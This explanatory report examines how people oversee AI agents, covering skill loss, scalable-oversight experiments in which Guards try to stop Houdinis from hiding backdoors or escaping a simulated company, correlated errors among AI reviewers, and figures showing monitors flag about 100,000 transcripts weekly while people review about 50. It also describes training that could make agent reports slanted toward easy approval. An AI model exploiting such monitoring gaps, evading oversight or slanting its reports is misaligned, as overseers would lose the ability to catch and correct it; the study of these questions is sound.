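*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who supervises an agent has to follow a long, fast-growing record of its actions and approve one request after another. Approval becomes a habit, and the supervisor gets less practice in the critical thinking the job requires.

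Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on people's approval, and a tired supervisor is more likely to approve a plan with a confident summary that is easy to skim. If developers count that approval as a success, training may favour such summaries, which make it even easier to approve the next plan without thinking. Reports would then become slanted even if no agent set out to mislead anyone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws on other people's research, and it presents the loop as a risk, not an observed effect.

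They consider the objection that people will adapt, just as people learned how far to trust search engines. They answer that search engines give people results to evaluate, but agents take actions that people have to authorise while the plan is still unfolding. They also think agents are improving too fast for people to catch up.

A critic could go further and argue that supervisors no longer need the skills that are fading. Most programmers can't write the machine instructions that a compiler produces, and few miss the ability. Anthropic expects remembering the details of a programming language to matter less than designing systems well. Malouf failed a coding test but thought he still understood architecture. Some results from Balepur and colleagues fit this view. The agent users did worst at recognising their own code, which a supervisor seldom has to do, and did as well as the others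 at predicting the effects of a change.

Other results are harder to dismiss. The agent users were also worse at saying what their code was for, and Shen and Tamkin's AI users had the most trouble finding errors, which a supervisor needs to do when an agent gets something wrong. The comparison with compilers is weak because a compiler translates an exact text by fixed rules, while an agent has to guess at whatever its user left unsaid, and somebody has to judge whether it guessed well.

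The disagreement is therefore about whether people can keep their judgement about design after they stop writing code. A good test for the payment program would be to ask why each order has a single identifier and what would go wrong if two cards shared it. An engineer might still answer correctly after years of only directing agents. We can't tell from the experiments, because their longest programming task lasted 50 minutes.

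## Experiments on AI systems that supervise other AI systems

If people lose the ability to judge what agents write, other AI models could judge it for them, but somebody would then have to judge those models. Some AI researchers propose to solve this with more layers of supervision. A person supervises a model she trusts, and that model helps her supervise a somewhat stronger one. Once she trusts the stronger model too, it helps her supervise the next.

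### Small judgements that add up

The idea draws heavily on iterated amplification, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano and two colleagues proposed in 2018. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the aim is to break a hard evaluation into simpler parts that people can supervise and recombine.

Suppose the engineer has ten minutes and several copies of an AI assistant to find out whether the payment program could ever charge a customer twice. She asks one copy whether every charge carries an identifier, another whether a repeated attempt reuses it, and a third what the bank does with two charges that share an identifier. Then she combines their answers. This is amplification, because she and the copies can together answer questions she could not answer alone. Next, developers train a new model to directly give the answers the whole group would have given.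 Copies of this model become the assistants in the next round, so each can handle a harder question. After many rounds, a single answer stands in for the work of a very large tree of people who each thought for ten minutes.

Each judgement in the tree is meant to be small enough for a person to make well, while all of them together are more than anyone could manage alone. A commenter on *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) quotes Ajeya Cotra's summary of the method, which starts from the worry that developers may only know how to make a model safe by having it imitate people closely. Amplification is supposed to make such a model far more capable than any person while keeping it safe.

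The engineer would learn a lot in the first round because her questions follow the program's design, and the third might alert her to the problem with two cards. But the trained model gives its answer without anyone having to ask those questions. If the method works, she can trust that answer, but she will understand the reasons for it only if she asks.

### How far a model can supervise a stronger one

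Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a chain would succeed. They had models play games in which a Guard tries to stop a Houdini from evading oversight, and rated each model separately as a Guard and as a Houdini on the Elo scale used in chess. If the Houdini's rating is D points higher than the Guard's, the Guard wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)). A Guard with an equal rating wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven.

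Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and flatten again once it played perfectly. The results from a simple counting game roughly matched this pattern. For the four games about oversight, they fitted lines to the ratings and used those lines to estimate how often a chain of supervisors would succeed when the strongest model was 400 points above the first trusted one in general ability.

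| Game | The Guard's task | Who gains more from greater ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find the one secret killer among them | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must choose between two models that argue for opposite answers | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor must spot a fault hidden in a program that passes its tests | Houdini | 10.0% |
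| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Guard | 9.4% |

The 51.7% for Debate is by far the highest figure, but it is barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The result for Backdoor Code is less alarming than it seems, because more capable Houdinis did better by more often producing a hidden fault that worked. Among the faults that worked, Guards found those written by more capable models no harder to spot.

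These estimates already assume the best number of steps for each game. More steps make each one easier, because each supervisor is closer in ability to the model it supervises. But every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose that the gap is 800 points, that each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role, and that a Guard's rating is 400 points higher than that of an equally capable Houdini. The formula then gives:

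| Steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 86% | 23% |

Four steps work best here. If the Guard had no advantage over an equally capable Houdini, one step would be best, but it would succeed only 1% of the time. Extra layers of supervision therefore help when catching a fault is easier than hiding one, and otherwise do harm.

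The success rates are rough extrapolations. The 14 models, all from early 2025 or before, spanned only 274 points of general ability, so no two were 400 points apart. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and multiplied the results as if the steps were independent, though they acknowledge that errors could build up or fade along a real chain. Yan and colleagues cite a study of six systems for running teams of agents, which found that one planted error could spread widely and leave the agents in lasting agreement on something false. General ability may also be a poor guide to how well a model supervises. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) found no sign that more capable AI monitors missed less, though the monitors did almost perfectly once told what to compare.

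No person supervised anything in these games. In Backdoor Code, the Guard's output was a vote on whether the program contained a hidden fault. That vote could help the engineer decide whether to release a program, but she would learn nothing from it about how the program works.

### People as judges

Debate might teach a person more, because the judge reads arguments and not just a verdict. In an early experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) gave people limited access to a text, along with arguments for two possible answers and counter-arguments to each. The arguments did not make people's answers more accurate.

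Later experiments had better results. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several that compared debate with a single adviser who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Both human and AI judges were more accurate with debate. When the adviser was human, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. The engineer who reads one page from her orchestrating agent has a single adviser, so a second agent assigned to criticise that page might help her.

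These experiments counted correct answers, but a judge can choose the right side without understanding the subject, for example because the other side was caught in a contradiction. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using this kind of oversight in production, and no literature on helping people themselves oversee large volumes of AI output.

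### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

Adding reviewers helps less when they miss the same faults. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI models make the same mistakes, using multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

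Kim and colleagues then had models grade each other without an answer key. A grader that shares a wrong answer marks it as correct, so graders overrated models less accurate than themselves. They underrated more accurate models because they marked down correct answers to questions they had got wrong. This is a problem for a chain of supervisors in which each is weaker than the model it judges.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models are that corrects for chance agreement. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions, so raw agreement makes them look alike. The measure divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts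 for each model's confidence.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67%, although on the multiple-choice version the Llama model had scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike. If this trend continues, AI reviewers will share more blind spots as people come to rely on them more.

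However, Goel and colleagues also found that stronger models can improve by training on answers from weaker models already specialised for the task. The stronger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, while the weaker models averaged 79.2%. The gains were larger when the two models made different mistakes, which suggests that a weak supervisor is most useful when it has information that the stronger model lacks.

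Studies have estimated how many independent reviewers a group of models is equivalent to. If N reviewers' errors have an average correlation of r, the group is equivalent to about N/(1 + (N−1)r) independent reviewers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate quantities and found a correlation of 0.91 between answers from the same model, so thirty copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), six leading models judged which of two answers was better. Their errors had a correlation of 0.44, so they were equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges.

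People's errors seem to be less correlated than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three well-known models and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At those values, six people would be equivalent to between 2.4 and 4 independent forecasters, and six models to only 1.2. Forecasting is very different from reviewing code, but the comparison suggests that a company may lose more independence than it expects when it replaces a team of human reviewers with AI agents.

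Using models from different companies doesn't reliably reduce shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as two of Google's Gemini models did. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also found that an auditor from another model family shared no fewer errors. But *Hidden Clones* (2026), which tested models that interpret images, found somewhat less overlap between families than within them. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation between Claude's and Gemini's errors on 62 tasks. A supervisor would do better to measure the overlap on her own kind of work than to assume that models from different companies make different errors.

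Mixing strong and weak models looks more promising. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of leading models and less capable open models had a correlation of only 0.07. The weaker models make more mistakes, but they are more likely than another strong model to catch something the strong ones all missed.

The way reviewers' findings are reported to the engineer also affects what she learns from them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A report saying only that most reviewers approved the program would hide the objection of the one that had found the fault. If the engineer saw the disagreement and the reasons on each side, she would know where to look, and could learn something about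 the program by working out which side was right.

Models are sometimes wrong without disagreeing. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports a test in which all 15 leading models were wrong on the same 3.3% of questions, far more than the average correlation between pairs of models would predict.

### People who each saw only a part

Iterated amplification also assumes that people can divide hard problems into parts that make sense on their own. The research organisation Ought helped test this using people in place of AI models.

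In an experiment that Goldhaber and Evans describe, 103 programmers worked in relay on mathematical programming problems in late 2018. Each spent ten minutes on a problem, then passed the code and notes to someone who had never seen it. They started 40 problems and solved four. One problem went through 41 people without being solved, probably because of a mistake in a single line that nobody found in ten minutes. One participant recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

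This is weak evidence that such problems can't be divided. The players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, while one person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Goldhaber and Evans also note that the players were new to the method and might have developed better strategies with practice.

Ought (2020) then tested whether people could at least judge an argument in pieces. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and supported those with quotations, while a second expert added quotations that counted against them. Each judge saw only one step of the argument. The main claim passed only if the judges accepted every step.

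Judges who saw the claim alone did no better than chance. With the full argument, the method judged 69% of the 49 claims correctly. It rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose the thresholds for these figures after seeing the results, and under some other settings accuracy fell to 55%. In a comment on Evans's announcement of the results, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), the researcher Wei Dai wrote that they did not seem very conclusive and that he could find no later ones.

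The judges' mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. This was clear from the whole review, but no short quotation could show it. Ought also examined the errors under a looser rule, under which nine of the false claims passed. In eight of them, judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing, a gap that is hard to spot when you can see only one piece of the argument.

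None of the judges read the review, and a fixed rule combined their answers. Even when the verdict was right, nobody who helped reach it understood the review. The experts, who had read all of it, did understand it.

### Wentworth's objection

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that anyone who has worked in a company could have predicted the relay's result. In a deliberately one-sided essay, he expects a business owner who knows what she wants and a lawyer who knows contract law to write a worse contract together than an owner who is also an expert in contracts would. He has also seen product designers do much better work when they can write the code themselves. He argues that companies would profit greatly from a general way to combine two people's knowledge, but haven't found one.

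An engineer who replied to Wentworth had a similar experience. On his ten-person teams, people had to keep explaining things to each other until their knowledge largely overlapped, because the best solution to a problem with a laser might be to change an algorithm. He thought that a hundred people who each had a tenth of the time would have failed completely. The aircraft engine makers also paid engineers to understand parts that the companies bought from suppliers.

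Others replied that copies of one AI model would have no office politics. Wentworth answered that most people in bureaucracies are already trying to help, and that a striking but false claim can travel up a hierarchy more easily than a dull, correct one even if nobody wants to deceive. Wei Dai objected that economists explain inefficiency in organisations by people's differing interests. Many of their explanations do depend on this, but Williamson expected control loss even among people who share the same aims. The AI agents in the telephone experiments also lost most of a news article, though they had no reason to distort it.

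Wentworth found another reply more convincing: a company has to train each employee to work in a new way, but developers can work out a good procedure once and give it to every copy of a model. In that case, he thought, supporters of dividing problems should make such procedures central to their proposals and test them on people. Critics also pointed out that large groups achieve things that individuals can't. Wentworth accepts that some work divides well, such as production-line work, but iterated amplification needs almost every part of a problem to divide.

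The two-card problem in the payment program is hard to divide among agents, even if each does its own part correctly, because someone has to know two facts to see it. One agent may know about the plan to split orders, and another may know how the bank treats repeated identifiers. Neither fact is a fault by itself, so an agent that checks only one will find nothing wrong.

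## What records and fieldwork show about people supervising AI agents

A company whose staff direct AI agents every day can use its own records to measure how much the agents produce, how much of that output people look at, and how often someone has to undo it. Short experiments can't capture these things. Anthropic has published many such figures about itself.

### Six agent hours for every human hour

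*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the agents that employees had started themselves worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Park (2026), in the Korean summary *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, puts the ratio in the research organisation at 19 to one. According to Park, the researchers added up the hours of every agent in a session, left out waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumed a 40-hour week for each employee. If employees work 60 hours a week, the company-wide ratio falls to four to one. The study also drew on employment records, calendars, surveys, message patterns and interviews with 17 employees.

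In these sessions, the agent spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. The title of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, quotes one employee. The 80% figure doesn't separate time supervisors spent thinking hard about an agent's question from time they were away from their desks. Agents still stop for people, which gives people a chance to learn what is going on, but every wait also gives the company a reason to make the agents stop less often.

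Staff have responded by adding layers of agents. Hochstein's *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) highlights examples from the study, including an agent that sorts other agents' requests and agents that review one another's output. Wilmers and colleagues call the work of managing agents "meta-work". Its share of employees' interactive sessions rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which relies on a *Guardian* article, reports the later figure as 22% of employees' time, but the researchers used a cruder measure. They used an automatic classifier to identify which of 2,000 one-line chat summaries were about managing agents, so a short chat could count as much as a long one.

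One engineer told the researchers that the agents were like children, who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. Management by exception also works badly when workers escalate everything.

The researchers also estimated how long a person would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week. They counted 0.75 words per token, the unit in which models produce text, and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results for four groups:

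| Department | Hours to read a week of agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

At that speed, 424 hours of reading is about 6.4 million words. An engineer who did nothing else all week would get through 9% of it. She would understand even less, because few people can follow unfamiliar code at 250 words a minute. But much of the output may be drafts, commands and failed attempts that nobody needs to read. By this estimate, engineers at Anthropic can't directly supervise everything. The estimate doesn't measure how well they understand what they read, or whether they choose the right parts to read.

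### Claude's ratings of Claude's work

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies regularly publish how much of their research and development AI performs, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee the agents. By Anthropic's figures, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means agents complete most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time.

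Quiroz-Gutierrez puts Anthropic's workforce at more than 3,500, so there were roughly eight agents per employee. The number per engineer or researcher must be higher, because many employees do other jobs. Davenport guessed that one person could oversee fewer than ten agents. If his guess is roughly right, Anthropic is probably near or past that limit.

Anthropic's models produced the ratings behind the 26%. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models that resemble them, although those judges were assessing whether answers were correct, not who had done the work. A Claude model might give Claude too much credit for leading a project. It might also give too little, for instance if the transcript shows an employee's instruction but not that the agent had suggested it the day before.

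Anthropic also uses a Claude model to judge whether coding sessions succeed, though this model may make the same mistakes as the agent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

Anthropic's staff have also been correcting agents, redirecting them and taking over from them less and less often for a year. Anthropic treats this as evidence that the code works, but the rate could also fall because supervisors are noticing fewer mistakes. Suppose agents make a mistake in 10% of sessions and supervisors notice four fifths of those mistakes, so they step in 8% of the time. If they later step in only 4% of the time, the agents may be making half as many mistakes, or they may be making just as many while the supervisors notice half as many. The second would happen if approval became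 a habit, as Mitchell and colleagues worry it does.

### From 100,000 flags to 50 human reviews

Anthropic uses AI systems called monitors to read other agents' activity and flag what a person may need to see. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) used the company's published documents to trace what happens to these flags. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and they want governments to require companies to disclose more.

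An AI monitor first reads the transcript of an agent's work. It flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, or about 100,000 a week. Other AI systems then filter and summarise the flagged transcripts. People review about 50 transcripts a week, roughly one in every 2,000 flagged.

Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues derive it. If 100,000 flags are one to two in every thousand transcripts, there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week.

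| Stage | Transcripts a week | For every million transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Agents finish a transcript | 50–100 million | 1,000,000 |
| A monitor flags it | About 100,000 | 1,000–2,000 |
| A person reviews it | About 50 | 0.5–1 |

People therefore review at most one transcript in a million. These figures cover only the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most. Each transcript probably covers much less than a day's work. If 30,000 agents produced all the transcripts, each agent would finish one every three to six minutes, though the agent and transcript counts may not cover the same agents.

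Pistillo and colleagues write in their summary that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity. The 50 reviews behind this rate are safety reviews, in which someone checks whether an agent did something harmful or forbidden. They don't include an engineer reading her own agent's code before accepting it, or a researcher checking an agent's results, so the rate doesn't measure how much code people read. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, so people there clearly still do a good deal of it.

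Even for safety, a tiny review rate is not necessarily dangerous. Suppose 20 of the week's 100,000 flags are serious. If the filters work perfectly, all 20 will be among the 50 transcripts that people review that week. If the filters are no better than random selection, people will see a serious flag only about once every two years. The risk therefore depends on how good the filters are, and Anthropic acknowledges that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". Apollo has tested the automated reviewers at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its researchers propose planting known flaws to test the human reviewers who come after the automated ones.

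Staff could also read a random sample of the flags the filters discard. If they read 300 and found nothing serious, they could be fairly confident that less than 1% of the discarded flags were serious. But there could still be nearly 1,000 serious ones a week, so they would need a much larger sample to rule out rare but dangerous cases.

The number of reviews is partly a choice. If a review takes half an hour, one person can do 50 a week with time to spare. Reviewing all 100,000 flags in a week would take 1,250 people, but reviewing 1% of them would take 13.

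OpenAI's published figures imply that its monitors sent between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 internal coding transcripts for review. That is at least ten times Anthropic's rate. But the two companies may count transcripts and reviews differently, so the higher rate doesn't show that OpenAI's people know more about what their agents do.

Human review also takes time to lead to action. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run didn't end until two and a half hours after that. This is perhaps because it takes longer to work out what an agent is doing than to notice that something is wrong. Pistillo and colleagues add that if an incident produced 5,000 flags, people who reviewed 50 a week would need about two years to get through them, although the company could presumably review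 them faster in an emergency.

### Who makes the decisions

Pistillo and colleagues divide AI research into carrying out the work, reviewing it and deciding what to do. They find that companies have delegated most of the execution and much of the review to AI, but less of the decision-making. People still set the general direction of research, and senior staff still decide whether to start a large training run or release a model.

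The summary goes further than this evidence supports by treating the 26% of work that Claude leads as a sign that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions, such as whether a model is safe to deploy. A person still approves the result when Claude leads a task, and the main text says that these decisions remain with people.

Pistillo and colleagues report that agents help create the tests for new models, then filter, summarise and analyse the results. An executive who decides whether to release a model may therefore depend on agents for much of what she knows about it, which leaves open who has real authority over the decision.

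A research project at Anthropic shows how little people may need to contribute. In April 2026 the company gave a group of AI agents the open question of whether a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. People chose the question and the scoring, and the agents designed every experiment. The score was how much they narrowed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' method did not work as well on full-scale models, and anyone who wanted to know why would have had to understand experiments that no person had designed.

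Some companies have said that people's understanding is at risk. Pistillo and colleagues quote one company's warning that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand", though this doesn't measure how often it happens. OpenAI has a similar concern about a future in which AI systems might design their own successors and people might be unable to oversee research they no longer understand.

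One Anthropic employee said that on good days they felt that everything was automated and nothing they did mattered. On days when everything broke, they realised that "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Storey's students discovered their cognitive debt in much the same way. The employee's account is a single remark, and Anthropic chose which remarks to publish, but a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing one.

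### A compiler built by 16 agents

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* follows a single product from start to finish, unlike the records described above, which count agents and transcripts. In early 2026 Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 agents to write a compiler for the programming language C without his active involvement. No agent coordinated the others. Each agent chose a problem, wrote a file to claim it so that no other agent would take it, merged its changes with the other agents' and started again.

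Carlini supervised the agents through tests. He spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, because he expected the agents to solve whatever problem the tests set, even the wrong one. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks to stop agents from submitting changes that broke existing code.

When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini therefore devised a test in which GCC, an established compiler, handled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler handled the rest. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault had to involve the agents' share of the files. This let each agent look for different bugs in different files.

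Within two weeks, for just under $20,000, the agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of most of the standard test suites. The programs it compiled ran more slowly than those compiled by GCC with all of GCC's speed improvements turned off. It had to call GCC for one step in starting Linux on some processors because the code it generated was too large.

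Carlini needed a good deal of knowledge to do this. He specified part of the design in advance, watched how the agents failed and thought of using GCC to divide the work. Someone who knew nothing about compilers could have checked the 99% figure but probably wouldn't have thought of the test that got the agents moving again. Carlini could control the work without knowing every line of code because he understood the problem and how the agents went wrong.

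Agents can also write far more than ends up in the product. The compiler's agents wrote 140 million tokens, which would take about 7,000 hours to read at the rate used in Anthropic's workforce study. Assuming ten words per line of code, the finished compiler would take 67 hours, about 1% of that time. An engineer with 424 hours of unread output may therefore have only a few hours of code to examine, although the rest may contain the reasons for the design.

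Carlini then tried hard to fix the compiler's remaining defects but didn't fully succeed. New features and repairs frequently broke what already worked. Naur would have expected this of a program without a living theory. But Carlini thought the model, Claude Opus 4.6, had nearly reached the limit of its abilities. Developers have released much stronger models since then, and one of these might repair the compiler easily even if no person understood it. An expert who studied the code might also succeed. We can't tell from Carlini's experiment whether the difficulty arose because no person understood the program or because the model wasn't good enough.

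A compiler is also unusually easy to supervise through tests. Programmers have written large test suites for C over decades, and GCC supplies a correct answer for almost any case. The engineer with the payment program has no finished version to compare it with. Carlini, who used to look for security holes in companies' products, warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done. He was uneasy at the thought of programmers releasing software they have never personally verified.

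### Evidence that the code is good

Wilmers and colleagues looked for signs that agents' code was worse than people's, as one might expect if people were losing control of what agents write. They found no difference between the two in the rates of deletion and reversal. Park explains that they compared code a person had an agent write with code the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. They counted how much of each was deleted within 90 days, how much of that was to fix bugs, and how often someone reversed a change.

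This is a careful comparison because it holds the programmer and the type of work roughly constant. But it covers only 90 days, and poor understanding may not show until someone wants to change the code a year later. People also can't delete faulty code until they find the fault. According to Park, engineers were submitting 5.1 times as many changes as in December 2025. If the same share of changes goes wrong, somebody will have to understand and fix about five times as many.

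Wilmers and colleagues also compared 192 engineers who had started using agents with 74 who hadn't, and found that those who had started produced much more code afterward. The engineers chose when to start, so those who expected to benefit most may have started first. Producing more code also doesn't necessarily mean understanding more, or even making more progress.

*When AI builds itself* defines good code partly as code that another engineer can understand and build on, which is close to the standard of working understanding. Many Anthropic staff thought that Claude's code was worse than people's in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though not all of them agreed. An engineer still has to read agents' code to understand it, but if they are right, she will find it no harder to read than a colleague's.

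Agents also find faults that people miss. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over old changes to its code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third of them is a real gain. But the sample leaves out bugs that the engineers caught and the reviewer might have missed. It also doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised, each of which takes up scarce attention.

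In April 2026, agents made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, partly because people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind. Without agents, repairs like these would realistically not get made, so people probably lost little understanding by delegating a job they had been putting off.

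### What employees and customers report

Surveys and interviews can show what logs can't, such as what people feel they no longer know. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* describes an earlier study in which Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53 people. The engineers reported higher productivity but worried about losing skills and working less with one another. Anthropic found at the time that its coding agent took about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from 10 six months earlier, so people had fewer chances to see what it was doing.

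One employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* said colleagues used to ask one another for small favours, such as help getting a script to run, and each favour made them a little more aware of each other's work. Claude now does these favours faster. Yet the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year before, and even technical staff who manage nobody spent 16% more. People may be using meetings to share what they used to pick up while helping each other, but the company had also tripled in size, which would produce more meetings anyway.

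A change in hiring may also affect who can supervise agents in future. The share of junior people among Anthropic's new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, as hiring managers looked more for judgement and the ability to work independently. Hochstein points out that senior engineers start out as juniors. Anthropic can hire people who developed their judgement elsewhere, but if the whole industry hired this way, such people would run short before long.

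Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) covers work outside the AI companies and draws on 66 interviews at 58 businesses that use Claude. 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, retells several of them. Some heavy users sent colleagues long documents that Claude had written, including seven pages of instructions for an IT department. Each document took the sender seconds, and colleagues then had to work out what it meant. People at one company called this a "Claude grenade". At another, the chief investment officer found that a financial forecast from an AI model used outdated assumptions.

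A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had never programmed, used Claude to build a program to monitor filtration and learned from Claude that it was written in Python. The inspector had a useful tool and knew what it was for, but would probably need Claude again to change it. The operations director of a large law firm considered building a recruitment dashboard the same way, but gave up the idea after working out what it would involve.

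An executive at another company discovered that employees were hiding how much time AI saved them because they wanted to use the ten hours a week they gained to walk their dogs. Their manager knew what work got done but had a false picture of how, which came from the employees and not the agents. Even when an agent writes an honest report, people can still distort it out of ordinary human motives.

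Anthropic ran or paid for all these surveys and interviews, and the businesses were its customers. It has reasons to stress both how capable its agents are and how responsibly it watches them. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers questioned the motives behind the workforce study, which came out before an expected stock-market listing. The published results include totals and charts but not the underlying data, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

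An outsider with access to internal evidence can help, up to a point. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined such evidence on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents its main conclusions without restriction, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR was allowed to tell readers where its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It added that much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. METR's readers are in much the same position as the engineer with her one-page report, except that METR told them what kind of evidence was missing.

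## Mathematics and science produced by AI: checked results and human understanding

METR's readers have to trust its account of the redacted evidence, but mathematicians who doubt a proof written by AI can have a computer check every step. In 2026 AI models solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. Outsiders confirmed the Riemann proof the day after its release, although nobody could yet explain why the theorem was true. Mathematics is therefore a good place to see what people still lack when verification is almost perfect.

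### What a proof checker guarantees

A formal proof spells out an argument in steps that each follow from the foundations of mathematics by a basic rule of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that people generally leave the checking to software because there are so many steps. The most popular checker among mathematicians is Lean, whose shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. People used to write formal proofs by hand, and the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. AI models can now translate long published proofs into formal ones in days or weeks.

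When a checker verifies the work, it matters much less how many agents handled it or how badly they reported on it. A garbled instruction or an overconfident summary can delay a proof, but it can't make a false one pass. Williamson's losses multiply because nobody repairs them as instructions pass down the layers, whereas in Lean a proof with a gap fails until somebody fills the gap.

The guarantee covers only the statement that someone has written in code. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard sets out four questions to ask about any AI-written proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists them: whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. Software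 can do most of the checking for the last three. For example, several independently written checkers can rerun a proof, so a bug in one is unlikely to let an error through. This precaution is sensible because Lean has had such a bug.

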